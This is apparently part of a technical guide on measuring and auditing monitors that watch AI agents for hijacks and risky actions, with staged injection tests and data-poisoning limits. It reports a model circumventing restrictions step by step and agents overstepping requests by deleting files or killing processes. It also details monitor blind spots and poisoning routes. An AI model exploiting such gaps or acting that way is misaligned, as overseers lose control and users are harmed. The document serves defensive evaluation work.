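In October 2026, the cloud data company Snowflake described a detector that reads complete agent sessions. Snowflake's reviewers examined 610 internal sessions that the detector had flagged. They confirmed 21, listed 2 as candidates, needed more context for 26, and found that the other 561 were authorised engineering and security work. Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if the candidates and unresolved cases all prove real. That is in the same range as the 7% calculated for the mail and payment company.

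The review covered only flagged sessions, so it gives no detection rate. A false-alarm rate can't be calculated either, because Snowflake doesn't state how many sessions the detector processed to produce the 610 flags. Snowflake also warns that the figures don't measure accuracy in production. The detector mainly targets users who direct an agent towards cyber misuse, rather than hijacks by outsiders.

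A second account by Snowflake describes a trial on about 12,000 sessions from ordinary engineering staff. The detector flagged three people. In the one real case, an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. In regular use, the detector reads about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. In another trial, on 6,000 sessions by penetration testers, it found risky activity for every participant but raised no alerts because the work was authorised. Exempting authorised work avoids many false alarms, but someone who hijacked a tester's agent might also avoid triggering an alert.

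Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives separate miss rates for real and synthetic actions. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a language model approves or blocks its riskier tool calls. A fast first check flags anything doubtful, and a second check reasons about what the first has flagged:

| | Real tool calls wrongly blocked (10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (1,000) |
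|---|---|---|---|
| first check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent, without any attacker involved, goes beyond what the user asked for, such as deleting shared files during a clean-up. The miss rate is three times as high for the real actions as for the synthetic ones, but the two sets also contain different kinds of behaviour, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of using synthetic data. With only 52 real cases, the 95% interval for their miss rate runs from about 8% to 30%. These cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

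*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. It found a considerably higher miss rate, particularly because some file edits never reach the classifier. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because users can review them through version control. Anyone who publishes a miss rate should therefore state whether it counts harmful actions that the monitor never receives.

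When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but a hijacked agent also gets several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of passing, 16% of hijacked agents would get an action through before the third block.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after the model got around restrictions, in one case through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. To test the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, though the paper gives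 no rates, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. A replay can't reproduce a session exactly, because the model may act differently each time. OpenAI has seen no serious circumvention since it restored access, but it would know only about cases that its monitoring or users noticed.

### Agents and hours without a monitor

A monitor can only flag sessions it receives. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists what one commercial product requires. The agent must run on Google's Agent Runtime and use version 1.2 or later of its Python development kit. Its logs must include prompts and responses and be kept in US storage that the scanner has permission to read. Somebody must then enable the analysis for that agent, although Google's *Agent Platform API* has a setting that enrols new agents automatically if they share the same log storage. Agents that don't meet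 the conditions don't appear in the list of agents to enable, so a company needs its own inventory to notice that one is missing. The overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The product analyses sessions without delaying the agent, so in the invoice example its alarm could come after the payment.

Monitors can also stop working. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a deployed agent system in which a watchdog program stopped and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. If this happened to the company's monitor in a 30-day month, a detection rate of 75% would fall to 57.5% for the month. The operators made the watchdog update a file regularly, and a separate job now checks the file's age. In another failure, the system's gateway was down for nine hours while three separate alarms failed, one because a quiet-hours filter suppressed even the emergency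 channel. The operators concluded that an alert must travel by a route that the failing component cannot take down.

### What a clean audit can prove

To look for misses, the company could have analysts read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions that raised no alarm. If the monitor detects 75% of the 100 hijacks, 25 remain among 98,926 unflagged sessions, and the audit should find

3,000 × 25 / 98,926 = 0.8

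of them on average. If the monitor detects only 9%, 91 hijacks remain and the expected number is 2.8.

The audit would be clean 47% of the time with the better monitor and 6% of the time with the worse one. A clean audit is therefore some evidence for the better monitor, but it doesn't rule out the worse one at the usual 95% confidence. Finding one hijack is even weaker evidence, since the audit would do so 36% of the time with the better monitor and 18% with the worse one. At €20 per session, the audit also costs €60,000, more than the €46,000 lost to 25 missed hijacks.

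It is safer to report a lower limit on the detection rate than a single estimate. The obvious estimate divides the hijacks caught by the hijacks caught plus the estimated number missed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that this gives exactly 100% whenever the audit finds no missed hijacks. If the audit finds one, it represents 33 in the month, so with 75 caught, the estimate falls from 100% to 69%. If an audit of 3,000 sessions finds none, there could still be up to 99 missed hijacks at 95% confidence. A company with 75 confirmed hijacks can therefore claim a detection rate of at least 43%, while a company with 9 can claim at least 8%.

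### Staged attacks in live traffic

The company can also test the monitor by staging attacks on its own agents. It plants instructions in working inboxes, directs any payment to an account it controls, and checks which of the resulting hijacks raise an alarm. It knows where the attacks are, so it doesn't have to search for misses. If the monitor flags 75 of 100 staged hijacks, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 65% to 83%, and if it flags 9, the interval is 4% to 16%. A hundred staged attacks therefore distinguish these two cases much better than 3,000 audited sessions.

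However, testing the monitor on attacks from the company's own generator would again measure only how well it detects that generator's attacks, so somebody who doesn't know the generator should write at least some of the test attacks. The company must also keep staged sessions out of its training data, calibration set and precision figures.

Live staging also tests the people who handle the alarms. If the monitor flags 75% of hijacks but analysts dismiss a fifth of those alarms, the company stops only 60%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment of this type with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or refused a coding agent's actions. The experimenters replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the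 dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

Inserting attacks into recorded sessions is safer than attacking live ones. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

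A staged test can also make a monitor look effective when nearly all the attacks would have failed without it. In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its latest models succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode or any other added safeguard, so the monitor had almost nothing to stop.

### Reading the most suspicious sessions first

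Analysts find more hijacks in an audit if they concentrate on sessions that score just below the threshold. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that the ideal sample would contain only the model's errors, but selecting it would require already knowing the labels. The auditor uses the scores instead, dividing the sessions into groups by score, sampling some groups more heavily, and correcting for the uneven sampling in the estimate.

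Take the earlier example, with a threshold of 2.33. About 8,200 unflagged sessions score between 1.33 and 2.33, and about 90,700 score lower. Suppose the analysts read 1,500 from each group. A hijack found in the upper group then stands for 5.5 sessions, and one in the lower group for 60.5. The error below is the standard deviation of the estimated number of missed hijacks:

| Real hijacks | Missed | Found by random audit | Found by weighted audit | Error, random | Error, weighted |
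|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| like the synthetic ones | 25 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 28 | 19 |
| centred at 1 | 91 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 54 | 62 |
| in a direction the score ignores | 99 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 56 | 74 |

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this kind of sampling for online comments and notes that a poor score cannot bias the estimate, because people still decide each case. But a poor score can make the estimate less precise, as the last two rows show. Weighted sampling works best when the monitor nearly caught the attack. A simple random sample gives a better estimate for attacks the monitor doesn't recognise at all, so part of every audit should remain random.

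### A second monitor

A second monitor can read every session and send an analyst the ones where it disagrees with the first. In one trial, Snowflake had three reasoning models review each trace, including those the detector had judged benign, and sent cases to people when the models disagreed. People would not have seen a case where all three models made the same mistake. Snowflake doesn't report how many misses the review uncovered.

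Running two monitors can also help estimate the total number of hijacks. If the monitors err independently, the total is roughly the number the first catches times the number the second catches, divided by the number both catch. The estimate is too low if both monitors are blind to the same hijacks. Suppose there are 100 hijacks, but the two monitors can recognise only the same 50, and each catches 40 of those, with 32 in common. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 hijacks, so each monitor appears to detect 80% of hijacks when it actually detects 40%.

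Even a person and a model may share blind spots. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and people refused only 6 of them. People would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. A second monitor is most useful if it reads something the first does not, such as the list of accounts on file.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many labels from a model with a few from people, which are used to correct the average error of the model's labels. In its tests on question answering, more accurate labelling models gave tighter limits on the deployed model's error rate. This would make the company's audit cheaper, but the audit can correct for hijacks that the labelling model misses only if people find some of them in their sample.

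### Retraining on the attacks already caught

New attacks and changes in normal work make retraining necessary, but most of the new labels come from alarms. Payment fraud detection has the same problem. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) notes that investigators can quickly label only a small share of transactions, those with the highest risk scores. The rest stay unlabelled until customers report something, possibly days later, and some customers rarely check their statements, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022).

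Retraining can make a monitor worse. Suppose that half of the 100 hijacks forward a whole mail folder to an outsider, and that about 100 legitimate sessions a month do the same. The true probability that such a session is a hijack is 50 in 150, or 33%. The monitor's score doesn't take forwarding into account, so the monitor flags 1% of these sessions, and analysts confirm 0.5 hijacks a month on average. If the company labels every unflagged session "legitimate", the probability in the training data is 0.5 in 150, or 0.3%. The retrained monitor then learns that forwarding a folder is almost always harmless.

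The company could train only on sessions that somebody has reviewed. This removes the false labels but leaves 1.5 forwarding sessions a month to learn from. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes the underlying choice in insurance, where an insurer can investigate the claims that look most like known fraud or use some investigations to learn about new types. If it only investigates the claims that resemble known fraud, its model may not converge on the right answer.

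Random reviews take too long to find attacks this rare. Reading 200 random unflagged sessions would uncover 0.1 mail thefts on average. If the analysts instead read 50 of the 150 sessions that forward a folder, they would find about 17. The company should therefore reserve some reviews for rare kinds of action, whatever their score, and record why it chose each session so that it can weight the results correctly.

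### Attackers who shift what counts as normal

A monitor that keeps learning from unreviewed traffic also learns from sessions that an attacker has influenced. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much damage this can do to a simple detector. It averages n normal examples to find a centre and flags anything further than a radius r from it. It adds each new example that it accepts to the average. The attacker knows the detector and its data at all times and can add examples, but can't change existing ones. The table gives the furthest that the centre can move towards a chosen attack, measured in radii, after i planted examples:

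| What the detector learns from | Limit on the shift | Example |
|---|---|---|
| everything it has accepted | ln(1 + i/n) | n = 1,000: at least 1,718 planted examples for one radius |
| a fixed number n of examples | i/n | n = 1,000: 1,000 for one radius |
| the same, but the attacker supplies a share ν | ν/(1 − ν) on average, however long the attack lasts | ν = 5%: 0.053 radii |
| the same, and updates stop if the false-alarm rate passes α | (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)) on average | ν = 5%, α = 0.5%: 0.058 radii |

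A detector that never discards old training examples is hard for an attacker to shift, but it adapts ever more slowly to legitimate changes. The third limit assumes that the detector still accepts all legitimate examples after its centre has moved. The fourth accounts for the detector starting to reject legitimate examples as the centre moves, which increases the attacker's share of the training data. The operator therefore has to watch the false-alarm rate and return to a safe version if the rate rises too far.

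Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack. Under the third limit, the attacker would need to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the simulated attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

For the company, 5.5% would mean 5,500 planted sessions a month, which few senders of false invoices could manage. But the required share depends on how far the attack lies outside the boundary. A hijack only 0.01 radii outside would need about 1%, or about ten sessions a month if the company keeps a separate model for a department with 1,000. The limits don't apply to neural networks, and they assume that the average of legitimate traffic stays where it was, although operators retrain because it moves.

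*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose and Lessard, 2025) calculates certified limits on the damage from attackers who watch a model learn and adjust their planted data as it changes. Most earlier certificates cover only attackers who alter the data once, before training, but attackers who adapt can do significantly more damage.

The company can avoid the most exposed arrangement by retraining in batches. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. The company can then test each new version on checked legitimate sessions and stored attacks, and keep the old version if the new one does worse.

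### What to recheck, and when

Resetting the threshold is quicker than retraining, and drift will make it necessary, although on benchmarks resetting alone restored the alarm rate more reliably than the detection rate. The company should not adjust the threshold to keep the number of alarms constant. If 2,000 hijacks arrived in one month instead of 100, holding the total at 1,074 alarms would raise the threshold from 2.33 to 3.05 and reduce detection of attacks like the synthetic ones from 75% to 48%. Setting the threshold on a calibration set of sessions checked to be legitimate avoids this.

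After a change, the 299 sessions needed for a 1% limit arrive in about two hours, but sessions from a single Monday morning are not representative. The company should spread the sample over at least a full week and use a stricter temporary rule for payments until the sample is complete.

The records have to support these checks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends logging the model version, tool arguments, retrieved documents, user approvals and detector outputs as well as the text. It also recommends written procedures for prompt-injection incidents, since the response may include quarantining an agent's memory. Apollo Research expects to repeat its attacks when a new version of a monitor appears or when the models it watches become riskier. The following schedule applies this to the company:

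| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| every day | Does the monitor score every session, including those of new agents? Does one staged attack produce an alarm that reaches an analyst? |
| every month | Review precision, a partly random audit of unflagged sessions, and the false-alarm rate for each department. |
| before connecting a new tool | Confirm that its arguments and results reach the log. Measure the tool coverage, stage attacks that use the tool, and collect legitimate sessions with it for calibration. |
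| before changing the agent's language model | Rerun normal tasks and staged attacks, because the new model may obey different instructions and work in a different style. Set a new threshold. Retrain any probe that reads the old model's activations. |
| before releasing a new version of the monitor | Rerun all stored attacks and list those that only the old version caught. Use a fresh calibration set. |
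| after an incident | Save the trace. Find out whether the session was unlogged, scored too low, or raised an alarm that somebody dismissed. Search older sessions for the same sender, account or text. Quarantine affected memory. Use some variants of the attack for retraining and keep others for testing. |
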